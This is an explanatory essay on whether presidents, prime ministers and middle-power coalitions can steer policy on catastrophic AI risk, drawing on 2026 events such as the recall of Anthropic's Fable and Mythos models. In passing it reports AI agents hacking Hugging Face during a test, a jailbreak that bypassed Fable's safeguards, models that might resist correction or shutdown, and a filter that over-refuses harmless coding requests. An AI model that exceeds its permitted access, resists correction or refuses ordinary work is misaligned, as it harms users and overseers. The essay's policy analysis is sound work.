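# Whether national leaders can steer global policy on catastrophic AI risk

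## What national leaders control, and what steering AI risk would mean

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that artificial intelligence causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control, through misuse or through the system's own actions. Some people who fear this hope to prevent it through national leaders, meaning the presidents, prime ministers and party leaders who direct a state's executive. But a leader's legal powers mostly end at the border, and a cyberattack or engineered pathogen that begins with a model built in one country can do its damage in any other. *International Governance*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, makes the standard argument that no country has a monopoly on AI development, so even if the United States regulated strictly, developers under laxer rules elsewhere could still build systems that endanger everyone.

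### The risk and the technology behind it

The more familiar half of the risk is misuse, such as using AI to help make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. The other half is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, loss of control would require three conditions together. AI systems would need capabilities that could undermine human control and a propensity to use them that way, and people would have to deploy the systems somewhere that gave them the opportunity.

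Experts disagree about how likely this is. Some find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never become capable enough or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems posed no immediate risk of this kind, but events since then have increased concern. Over the summer AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, during an OpenAI test. In September a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* reports that in the same month Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

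Most of the concern centres on frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. The term entered AI policy with a July 2023 white paper. A Lawfare article by the same writers explained that it meant models that were both at the leading edge and potentially dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. Common usage has since dropped the second condition, which matters for regulation because a model at the frontier today will have fallen behind it in a year but will be just as dangerous.

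Compute is the specialised chips and data centres that developers need to train and run AI models. It is bulky and expensive, so governments can find it more easily than an algorithm. As Finland's foreign minister, Valtonen, pointed out in *AI and a Case for European Confidence*, countries cannot stockpile computing power like grain, because machines age and software changes.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them, whereas the developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and can switch off access. Misuse of open-weight models is also harder to prevent and trace, as IISD, a sustainable-development institute, highlighted in its summary of the international report.

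### Where models and chips come from

In late 2026 the strongest public models come from a few American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, counts only four substantive providers of closed models. The best open-weight models come from China. The leading open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January, according to an index from the research group Epoch AI.

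Chip production depends on companies in several countries. American firms, above all Nvidia, design most of the leading AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of them, and South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung supply much of the fast memory used with them. TSMC depends on lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced kind. Japanese firms supply other equipment and materials that manufacturers would struggle to replace. The United States has therefore relied on Dutch and Japanese cooperation in its effort, begun in October 2022, to keep advanced chips and chipmaking tools out of China. CeSIA notes that China has responded by investing more in its own chip industry.

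A leader's influence therefore depends a good deal on the layer of the industry involved. A Dutch prime minister has no frontier developer to regulate, but ASML needs a Dutch government licence to export its most advanced chipmaking machines. Most frontier developers are subject to American law, but a US president still depends on chip factories in Taiwan.

### Who can order what

A head of state formally represents a country, and a head of government runs its executive. In the United States one person does both. In most parliamentary systems the head of state is a monarch or a largely ceremonial president, and the prime minister governs. Some countries divide the work, such as Finland, where the president leads foreign policy together with the government and the prime minister handles most domestic matters. A Finnish position on global AI policy can therefore need both. *Presidentti Stubb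 ja Norjan pääministeri* (Office of the President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists both among the 22 leaders from 20 countries who called in September 2026 for the most advanced models to stay under human control.

China fits neither label well. The premier is head of government, but the most powerful office is general secretary of the Communist Party. Xi Jinping holds that office and is also state president and chairman of the military commission.

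A US president can order a great deal alone, as long as the constitution or an existing statute gives the authority. The clearest examples so far involve one company, Anthropic. In February 2026 Donald Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after it refused Pentagon contract terms that would have allowed "any lawful purpose". The company had wanted exemptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In early March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its models in government work. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes both steps as background to a more drastic one on 12 June, when the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United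 States and the company's own non-citizen staff. Anthropic could see no way to comply except by disabling the models for everyone, which it did that night.

Congress did not vote on any of this. But a president needs Congress to pass new laws or appropriate money, and a successor can revoke the president's executive orders on the first day in office.

A prime minister in a parliamentary system can usually order less alone than a president can. But a prime minister with a secure majority in parliament can often turn a decision into binding law within months, which a president facing a hostile Congress cannot do. In a coalition government, the smaller parties have to agree to the law first. The majority can also remove the prime minister.

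China's party leader faces no opposition legislature or independent court. The party controls senior appointments in the ministries, the judiciary and the state-owned companies, and private firms rarely defy it in public. The limits on the leader's power are more practical than legal. Local officials and companies have their own interest in growth, and subordinates have reasons to tell their superiors that a policy is working when it is not.

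None of these leaders can order a laboratory in another country to stop. When the US government forced Anthropic's models offline, Emmanuel Macron, the president of France, a nuclear-armed G7 state, could do little but comment. He called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of frontier models but criticised their response as "strictly nationalist", the trade publication Capacity reported.

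### The levers

Leaders have seven main instruments for acting on AI, and few of them work without somebody else's consent.

| Lever | What the leader does | Who can frustrate it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decree | Directs the executive under powers it already has | Courts; the next leader |
| Legislation | Gets new duties, penalties and budgets enacted | The legislature |
| Procurement | Decides which AI the state buys and on what terms | Suppliers who refuse the terms; courts |
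| Export control | Limits what goods, software or know-how may go to foreigners | Smugglers; countries that sell substitutes |
| Market access | Makes sales in the country conditional on safety rules | Companies willing to leave the market |
| Treaty | Commits the states that join to common limits | States that stay out; often the legislature at home |
| Convening and public persuasion | Hosts summits, signs declarations, makes speeches | Anyone who declines to listen |

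Leaders can issue decrees quickly, but the effects are narrow. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the change as the start of an era. Such an order can settle what federal agencies write in their documents. A legal definition took more work, and *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft one. Outside the US government, "superintelligence" generally still means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental work.

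Legislation takes longer to pass but is more durable. As of September, the United States had only a voluntary national framework for AI companies, under which the government can get up to 30 days of early access to new models, Axios reported. Proposals pending in Congress ranged up to a permanent ban on superintelligence.

Conditions on market access can change what companies do outside the jurisdiction that sets them, because a company may find it cheaper to follow one strict set of rules everywhere than to build two versions of a product. Scholars call this the Brussels effect, after the European Union, which often sets standards that companies far outside it follow. Convening is the easiest power to use, since a leader can sign a joint text without any change in the law. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), issued on 9 November, is one such text, and it affirms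 a "common responsibility" for building advanced AI safely.

A leader can control several policies and still use them inconsistently. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who served briefly in the Trump administration, complained in a post on X, quoted by Kahn, that the same government favoured selling advanced chips to China and wanted to stop the British from using America's best models.

### Four degrees of steering

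People who say a leader can "steer" AI risk may mean any of four things, and much of the disagreement comes from switching between these meanings.

- *Setting the agenda.* Other governments, companies or voters take up the issue because the leader raised it.
- *Changing conduct at home.* Developers and officials under the leader's own jurisdiction act differently.
- *Changing conduct abroad.* Developers or governments outside that jurisdiction act differently.
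- *Lowering the risk itself.* Catastrophe becomes less likely than it would have been had the leader done nothing.

These are claims about effects. CeSIA also describes the stages of an international policy, from agenda-setting through decision and implementation to evaluation, but a government can carry a policy through every stage without reducing the risk. Lowering the risk is also by far the hardest of the four to demonstrate, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe.

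A leader who succeeds at one degree of steering may still fail at the next. Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 brought together 28 countries and the EU and put frontier risks on the international agenda. The United States attended and has most of the frontier developers, but almost three years later it still had no binding national rules. At the UN in September 2026, by Aguirre's account, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI and several leaders pressed for stronger controls, while Trump, the leader with the most direct authority over the companies concerned, rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

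The June order against Anthropic shows a different gap. It changed conduct at home within hours and cut off users abroad, but whether it made anyone safer is much less clear. Anthropic said officials had acted after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but that the same technique would draw similar capabilities out of other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the order did not cover. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, thought the order would push Chinese-born researchers in American laboratories to return to China, which would strengthen its developers. Ball speculated that people worried about existential risk might welcome the order because it could slow AI development. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the government withdrew the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days. Mythos came back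 with added safeguards, which may count as a modest gain, but it is hard to argue for more than that from so short an interruption at one company.

A leader's policy can change conduct abroad in ways that make matters worse. CeSIA cites American export controls on satellite technology in the 1990s. In response, foreigners learned to do without American suppliers. The US share of the market fell from 73% to 25% in a decade, while China developed its own capability faster.

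A leader does not have to pass through the degrees in order. The 2022 chip controls targeted conduct abroad from the start, and CeSIA attributes them mainly to worries about weapons and economic dominance, with AI safety at most a minor motive. A leader pursuing other goals may raise or lower catastrophic risk without ever having mentioned it.

### Four positions

Those most confident in national leadership think the US president can steer global AI policy, because most frontier developers are subject to American law and much of the chip supply depends on American technology. Others put their hopes in a coalition of middle powers, states with real economic or diplomatic weight other than the United States and China. These states could pool their compute, energy, talent and data to avoid what a memo from Uppsala University (2026) describes as a choice between dependence on foreign AI and falling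 behind. A more pessimistic group believes only Washington and Beijing together can steer policy, since each has reason to fear that slowing down alone would give the other the lead. Sceptics think no national leader can, because research and downloadable models spread faster than any government can contain them.

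## The case that the US president can steer

The three leading frontier developers are all subject to American law, including Google DeepMind, which has its head office in London but an American parent company. A US president who wanted to delay a dangerous model could therefore have a federal agency write to the developer, while a European prime minister would have to persuade a foreign government or company.

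The other half of the case is that the president can act quickly. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that within a month the leading companies were cooperating with a White House effort on powerful models, partly to avoid "more draconian steps", and that the Commerce Department had new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June. Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent the letter that took Anthropic's two newest models offline. Congress passed no frontier AI law in those nine weeks or in the six months that followed.

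US presidents can influence AI companies because the companies need things the government controls, such as contracts, security clearances and permission to sell abroad. Just Security, a law and policy forum, describes Trump as regulating by controlling the movement of goods, funds and information, backed by government alliances with self-interested business elites where coercion is too weak. A president doesn't need to control every developer in the world, because whoever decides when the most capable models reach the public, and on what terms, has influence over the whole field.

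### Powers already on the books

The most complete survey of these powers is the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* (2024). The Institute considered whether a president could run a complete oversight regime without new legislation, one that would track and license both AI chips and the creation of frontier models, and license the models' release. Its short answer was no. The powers it found each cover only part of such a regime, and Congress wrote them for other purposes. The Institute also thought that presidents should almost never build a licensing system for a transformative technology without asking Congress.

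It ranked the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, as the most useful fragment. A president can invoke the act for "national defense", a term Congress has repeatedly broadened. Official guidance extends the act's main powers to cyberattacks, pandemics and catastrophic disasters. One section lets the government demand information from companies. Joe Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report on the training, security and safety testing of their largest models, under an order that Trump later revoked.

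The act also lets a president put government contracts ahead of private ones and allocate materials, services and facilities. In theory, the Commerce Department could reserve scarce chips for developers that met safety conditions, or order other developers to work on something less dangerous. The Institute thought this unlikely. No president has used the allocation power since the Cold War, and during the Covid-19 pandemic the government used its priority over private contracts to increase production of masks and ventilators, rather than to restrain an industry.

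Section 708 of the act comes closest to what people worried about catastrophe want. It lets a president approve voluntary agreements among companies and gives the companies a defence against antitrust suits over actions they take to carry out those agreements. The Institute suggested that developers could use it to adopt common safety standards, or even to pause or pace the growth of their training runs. But the companies would have to want the agreement, and Trump's June order did not invoke the section. Congress also has to keep renewing the act. The 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025, though officials were still threatening to use the act in February 2026.

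The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or national, after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The president could use this power to make American developers pass a safety evaluation before they sell subscriptions overseas, or to make foreign developers meet security rules before they sell in the United States. The act would not cover a model that an American company sold only to Americans. Congress also exempted "information" and "informational materials", and it is unclear whether that includes model weights.

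The president's nearest thing to an off switch for AI may be an emergency power in the Communications Act of 1934. It allows a president who proclaims a war or national emergency to close or take over certain electronic devices, which arguably include the computers in data centres. No president has ever used that provision, and the Institute could not tell whether courts would extend it to AI.

The executive branch can use export controls without an emergency. The Commerce Department keeps a list of more than 3,000 items that need a licence for some or all destinations, and showing a controlled item to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. Commerce can also bypass the list by telling a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular transaction needs a licence because of the risk of a forbidden use or user. The letter takes effect immediately, without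 the public consultation that a new rule would usually require. Nvidia received one in August 2022 about selling certain chips to China and Russia.

These export controls generally no longer apply once a developer has put software online for anyone to download, so they are a poor tool against open-weight models. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules against publishing encryption software as a prior restraint on speech. The Institute thought the government might have a better case for restricting model weights, because they only tell a computer what to do and no human can read them.

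Procurement is easier to defend in court. A president can attach safety conditions to federal contracts if the conditions have a reasonably close connection to economical and efficient purchasing, and judges apply that test leniently. But a developer can avoid the conditions by doing without federal money. The Institute suggested partly closing that gap by barring contractors from dealing with companies that ignored the conditions, and expected such a rule to survive a legal challenge.

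A supply-chain designation penalises a company through government procurement. Congress gave the Pentagon one version of this power in 2010 because it feared that a globalised technology industry had left military networks open to attack. It passed a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, in 2018. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains the limits of the 2010 law. The law applies only when there is a danger that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The company then loses access to sensitive military systems, but the law does not let the secretary bar it from other agencies or from the rest of its customers' business.

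### The June order and the recall of Fable and Mythos

The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which may happen before the public launch.

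Only cyber capabilities count towards the threshold, so a model that could help design a pathogen, or that resisted correction by its developers, would not qualify on those grounds alone.

The order says it does not create a licensing system, but that statement covers only what "this section" authorises. A later clause leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, so on paper Trump had not ruled out what Commerce did ten days later.

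On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. After the government learned of this, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter that required a licence before any foreign person could use either model.

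Law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation on items at unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence services in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

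Both grounds were a stretch. Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give Commerce authority over remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have it. And a regulation about particular countries' intelligence services was an odd basis for shutting out every foreigner. Such letters are fairly routine in the chip trade, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out, but none had been so broad.

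The government backed down in stages. On 26 June it sent a second letter that let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, including foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. According to Fortune (2026), the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to give government testers expanded early access to models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, quickly report serious jailbreaks (methods of getting past a model's safeguards), and provide staff and compute for joint research.

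The episode also affected OpenAI, a competitor that was under no such order. OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported that the administration gave the "green light" for a broad launch in early July. In August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework and then declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps add up to licensing even though no single one of them creates it. That seems to describe accurately how the largest developers behaved that summer. It is less clear that the arrangement would hold against a developer willing to fight, and the government had already encountered such a developer.

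### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

On 24 February Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to drop its restrictions on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. He said that if the company refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile because, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later observed, one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

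Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. The government's purchasing agency suspended access at once, the personnel office blocked Claude, and within a week the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and others had cut it off too. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic "per POTUS". Hegseth went further and announced that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic.

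Government lawyers could not defend a ban that wide. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley, the Justice Department told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

The Pentagon had relied on two statutes for separate designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August the California court ruled for the company on nearly every claim under the 2010 law. The government had set out its entire rationale in a four-page memo. Officials conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The only remaining rationale was distrust of a company that had publicly criticised the department. The court found that the government had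 unlawfully retaliated against protected speech and denied Anthropic due process, and that Hegseth's ban on dealing with contractors exceeded the statute. But it accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier.

A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result under the 2018 law, upholding the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. In April it had refused to suspend the designation while the case went on, since it would not lightly override the Pentagon's judgment during an active military conflict. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that at the May hearing Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote for the majority, said AI three months later would be "totally different from the AI of today", which makes assurances about the current model less useful. Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented,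 saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

The judges interpreted different statutes, but they also disagreed about the Constitution. The majority held that Hegseth had not exceeded any limits under the 2018 law or the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that sided with the executive.

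The president could take away a large customer in an afternoon, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal at about the same time. But Anthropic kept both of the restrictions that had started the dispute, despite months of pressure.

### How much steering this amounts to

Events in 2026 showed that a US president can change how domestic AI developers and federal agencies act. Developers delayed launches, let in government testers and rewrote safeguards because officials asked or ordered them to, and federal agencies changed suppliers within days. No other national leader has comparable influence over frontier AI companies.

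This influence mainly affected the release and sale of existing models. None of the steps limited what a company could train. That is a serious gap, because a model can do damage before its release. The AI agents that hacked Hugging Face over the summer, for example, did so during a test by OpenAI. The June order invites developers to tell the government about models under development, but it doesn't require them to do so or to stop development.

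The evidence that the June recall reduced catastrophic risk is weak. Anthropic later tested its claim that other public models had the same abilities. Even in the one case where Fable had shown how to exploit a flaw, every model the company tried could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it also reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre examined Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The new filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also refuses more harmless coding requests. So the recall closed one route to abilities that an attacker could get elsewhere. The promise of earlier government testing may prove more valuable, if later models are more dangerous and the testers find the problem in time.

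Abroad, the letter affected customers much more than developers. Foreign users lost access to Fable for more than two weeks, while Moonshot did not have to do anything about Kimi.

The president also did not always push towards caution. The Pentagon dispute began because the government wanted fewer restrictions on the military use of AI. Anthropic had justified its restrictions partly on safety grounds, because it believed Claude could not reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare. A president who can steer AI policy will make it safer only if they want to.

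### What only Congress can supply

Three proposals pending in early December 2026 indicate what a president lacks. The AI policy publication Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has the lightest standards and would set no binding federal safety rules. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities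 grow.

| Step | What a president can do alone | What takes an act of Congress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test models before release | Ask for access, with the threat of other powers behind the request | A duty on every frontier developer |
| Block a release | Restrict access by foreigners, on disputed authority | A clear power to block release at home |
| Slow development | Approve a voluntary agreement between companies | Binding limits on the growth of capabilities |
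| Put evaluators inside companies | Negotiate it company by company | A right of entry |
| Make developers pay for harm | Set terms in the government's own contracts | Liability to third parties |

Congress also has to provide the money, and the June order is expressly subject to the availability of appropriations. In June, Anthropic offered staff and compute for testing. A testing programme that depends on such help from the companies it tests is cheap but not very independent.

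Legislation would be much slower, though. Most of the measures in the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment, and in 2026 a new generation of models arrived every few months. The Commerce letter reached Anthropic three days after the models' release. Even people who think the letter was a mistake might want someone to be able to act that fast when the danger is real.

### Objections

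Lawyers most often object that the statutes do not give the president this much power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the June directive partly on that ground. A defender of presidential power can answer that Anthropic obeyed anyway. The company received the letter at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and announced the same day that it disagreed but was complying. A legally doubtful order may be enough in an emergency, since courts take months to rule and tend to defer on national security in the meantime.

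That answer works for a short interruption, but a president who wanted to stop a dangerous line of research for a year would have to defend the order in court while the company lost money every day. A thin record did not hold up in court in California. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce could put an order on firmer legal ground by publishing technical thresholds for all developers, but Congress or the courts would still have to settle the dispute over remote access.

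Presidents could also use these powers to reward friends and punish critics. A federal court has found that this already happened in the Pentagon case. The Center for American Progress imagines a White House using secret rules for choosing trusted partners to give the Republican National Committee, but not the Democrats, early access to a new model before an election. It also imagines a White House holding back one company's model while letting a competitor in which the president's family had invested release its own.

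The June recall is weaker evidence of favouritism. OpenAI also had to delay GPT-5.6, and the Center concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But the threat of retaliation is bad for safety, because every developer has known since February that refusing a military use on safety grounds can lose it the government's business, and that a competitor may be ready to take the contract.

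The objection about concentrated power is more fundamental, because some people who fear a catastrophe see a single person's control of the most capable AI as one of the outcomes to prevent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" in a January 2026 essay and wanted a hard line against abuses within democracies as well as outside them. The company argued in its petition for a rehearing that the appeals court had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

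Hegseth had worried about the power of companies instead. In a February post that the California court quoted, he wrote that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would decide the future of the armed forces. The same concern applies to frontier models. Without government authority over these models, a few company leaders whom voters cannot remove decide what is safe enough to release. But an elected president who decides in secret is only a partial improvement. The June order shows how much can depend on one person's mood. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting top AI executives.

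Some critics of the June recall would still let the president stop a release. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a clear but temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law. Such a law would let the president act almost as quickly as now and make the power harder to abuse.

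It would do less for people outside the United States. The June letter classed both a hospital in Canada and a military intelligence service in China as foreign persons. No vote in Congress or ruling by an American court gives the Canadian government a say in the next letter.

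## The case for a coalition of leaders without the United States or China

Governments that have no say over Washington's decisions can still act together. On 21 September 2026 Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, and leaders or ministers from 19 other countries called for tighter control of frontier AI. None of those countries has a frontier developer. Seven weeks later Canada signed a second text in Paris, this time alongside OpenAI and Anthropic.

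Both texts rely on a theory about the order in which countries join. First, a few committed middle powers agree on rules for testing and releasing models. They share specialists, because few of them could staff a good testing institute alone, and they bargain with AI companies as one large market instead of twenty small ones. As more countries join, staying out becomes a greater disadvantage, until an American or Chinese leader would rather help write the rules than follow rules that others wrote.

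ControlAI, a London campaign group, argues that as few as two or three middle powers could go a long way towards a ban on superintelligence if they were extremely motivated to get one, even if much of what they did was to motivate the United States. Big institutions are often slow to start things, so a small country might convene the first talks and build public support, and Washington could take over the negotiations later. The plan depends mostly on that last step, which a small country cannot force Washington to take. For that reason, some people who share ControlAI's fears would rather concentrate nearly all the effort in the United States.

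### A treaty that penalises outsiders

ControlAI and Conjecture, an AI company that works on safety, have also drafted an agreement for middle powers in case Washington refuses. Its members would try to stop any country, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence.

The draft starts from the position of a country that can neither win the AI race nor stop it. Such a country can ally with a superpower and hope that its ally will still respect its sovereignty after gaining an overwhelming lead, a gamble the drafters call the "Vassal's Wager". Chatham House, a London think tank, describes a similar choice more favourably. A state that commits fully to one superpower's AI ecosystem may get guaranteed access, preferential treatment, security and lower costs in return. ControlAI and Conjecture object that the superpower must also keep its own AI under control, which the smaller partner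 can barely influence.

Members of their coalition would submit to verification that nobody was building superintelligence. The drafters take the details from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a model treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. The treaty restricts research that advances frontier AI or that could undermine the verification methods. Countries might lift the restrictions once researchers had a years-long record of success in aligning AI with human intentions. But MIRI expects the United States and China to lead, and it concedes that methods for catching secret violations do not stop a country from breaking the rules openly.

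ControlAI and Conjecture propose using trade restrictions to deal with open defiance. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and limit imports of outsiders' AI services. The agreement would set red lines for AI research and a penalty for crossing each one. Penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In an extreme case, members could treat dangerous AI research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. Members would impose each penalty together, so that the punished country could not easily retaliate against just one of them.

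The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and at least 20% of its population. Until then, members would bear little burden and provoke nobody. The drafters wanted thresholds high enough to put pressure on a superpower but low enough to reach without one. By a rough count, the 20 countries behind the September call have about 15% of world output but only about 6% of the world's people. Adding the rest of the EU would take them past the output threshold, but they would still have only about half the population they need. In practice, the coalition would have to recruit India, or several countries the size of Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil.

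The drafters hope that as the coalition grows, the superpowers will eventually have more reason to join than to stay out. Each could badly weaken its rivals by joining, and the last one outside would face the rest of the world alone. The drafters admit that this depends on timing. A superpower that thinks superintelligence is close may accept enormous temporary losses for a chance at permanent dominance, so even a total embargo might not stop it.

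Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, credits the paper with honesty about what such a strategy would require, but calls the strategy "an outright impossible sell" in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*. The plan has no off-ramps, offers large rewards to any member that defects, and would have middle powers threaten a country that has been their ally with sabotage of critical digital infrastructure. Instead of fighting the whole coalition, Washington could offer each member a separate deal on trade or defence. ControlAI's side has suggested heavy penalties for defectors, but accepts that superficial commitments would be easy to break and that the coalition would need members who were deeply convinced of the danger. This is the plan's greatest weakness, because a coalition large enough to frighten a superpower would have to include many governments that joined for other reasons.

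### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have so far preferred persuasion. In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. GZERO Media (2023) reported that experts particularly praised him for getting China to take part, but judged the declaration that 28 countries signed to be more a statement of intent than a binding agreement. By contrast, the order Joe Biden signed that same week legally required developers to report on their largest models.

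The most useful results of the Bletchley summit were institutions. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to test models, and several other countries copied it. Governments also commissioned the international scientific report that Yoshua Bengio chairs. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to publish frameworks explaining which risks they would consider intolerable.

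Later hosts shifted the emphasis, giving more room to investment and access than to catastrophe. France called its February 2025 meeting an "action" summit, and India called its February 2026 meeting an "impact" summit. The United States and Britain refused to sign the 2025 declaration. Also in February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the international network of such institutes later dropped "safety" from its name too.

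The institute survived the change of fashion and two changes of prime minister. In November 2026 Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, relied on a letter from the institute when he warned Parliament about losing control of AI. Sunak's declaration had little direct effect on what developers built, but the institute he funded was still testing models three years later.

### The September call

Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, began the new round. The week before the launch, after Evan Hubinger's public warning, Støre argued that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products (Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026).

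In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which is barely a page long, the leaders ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make trusted evaluation available to countries in every region. Their most ambitious request is for UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI models cross capability thresholds.

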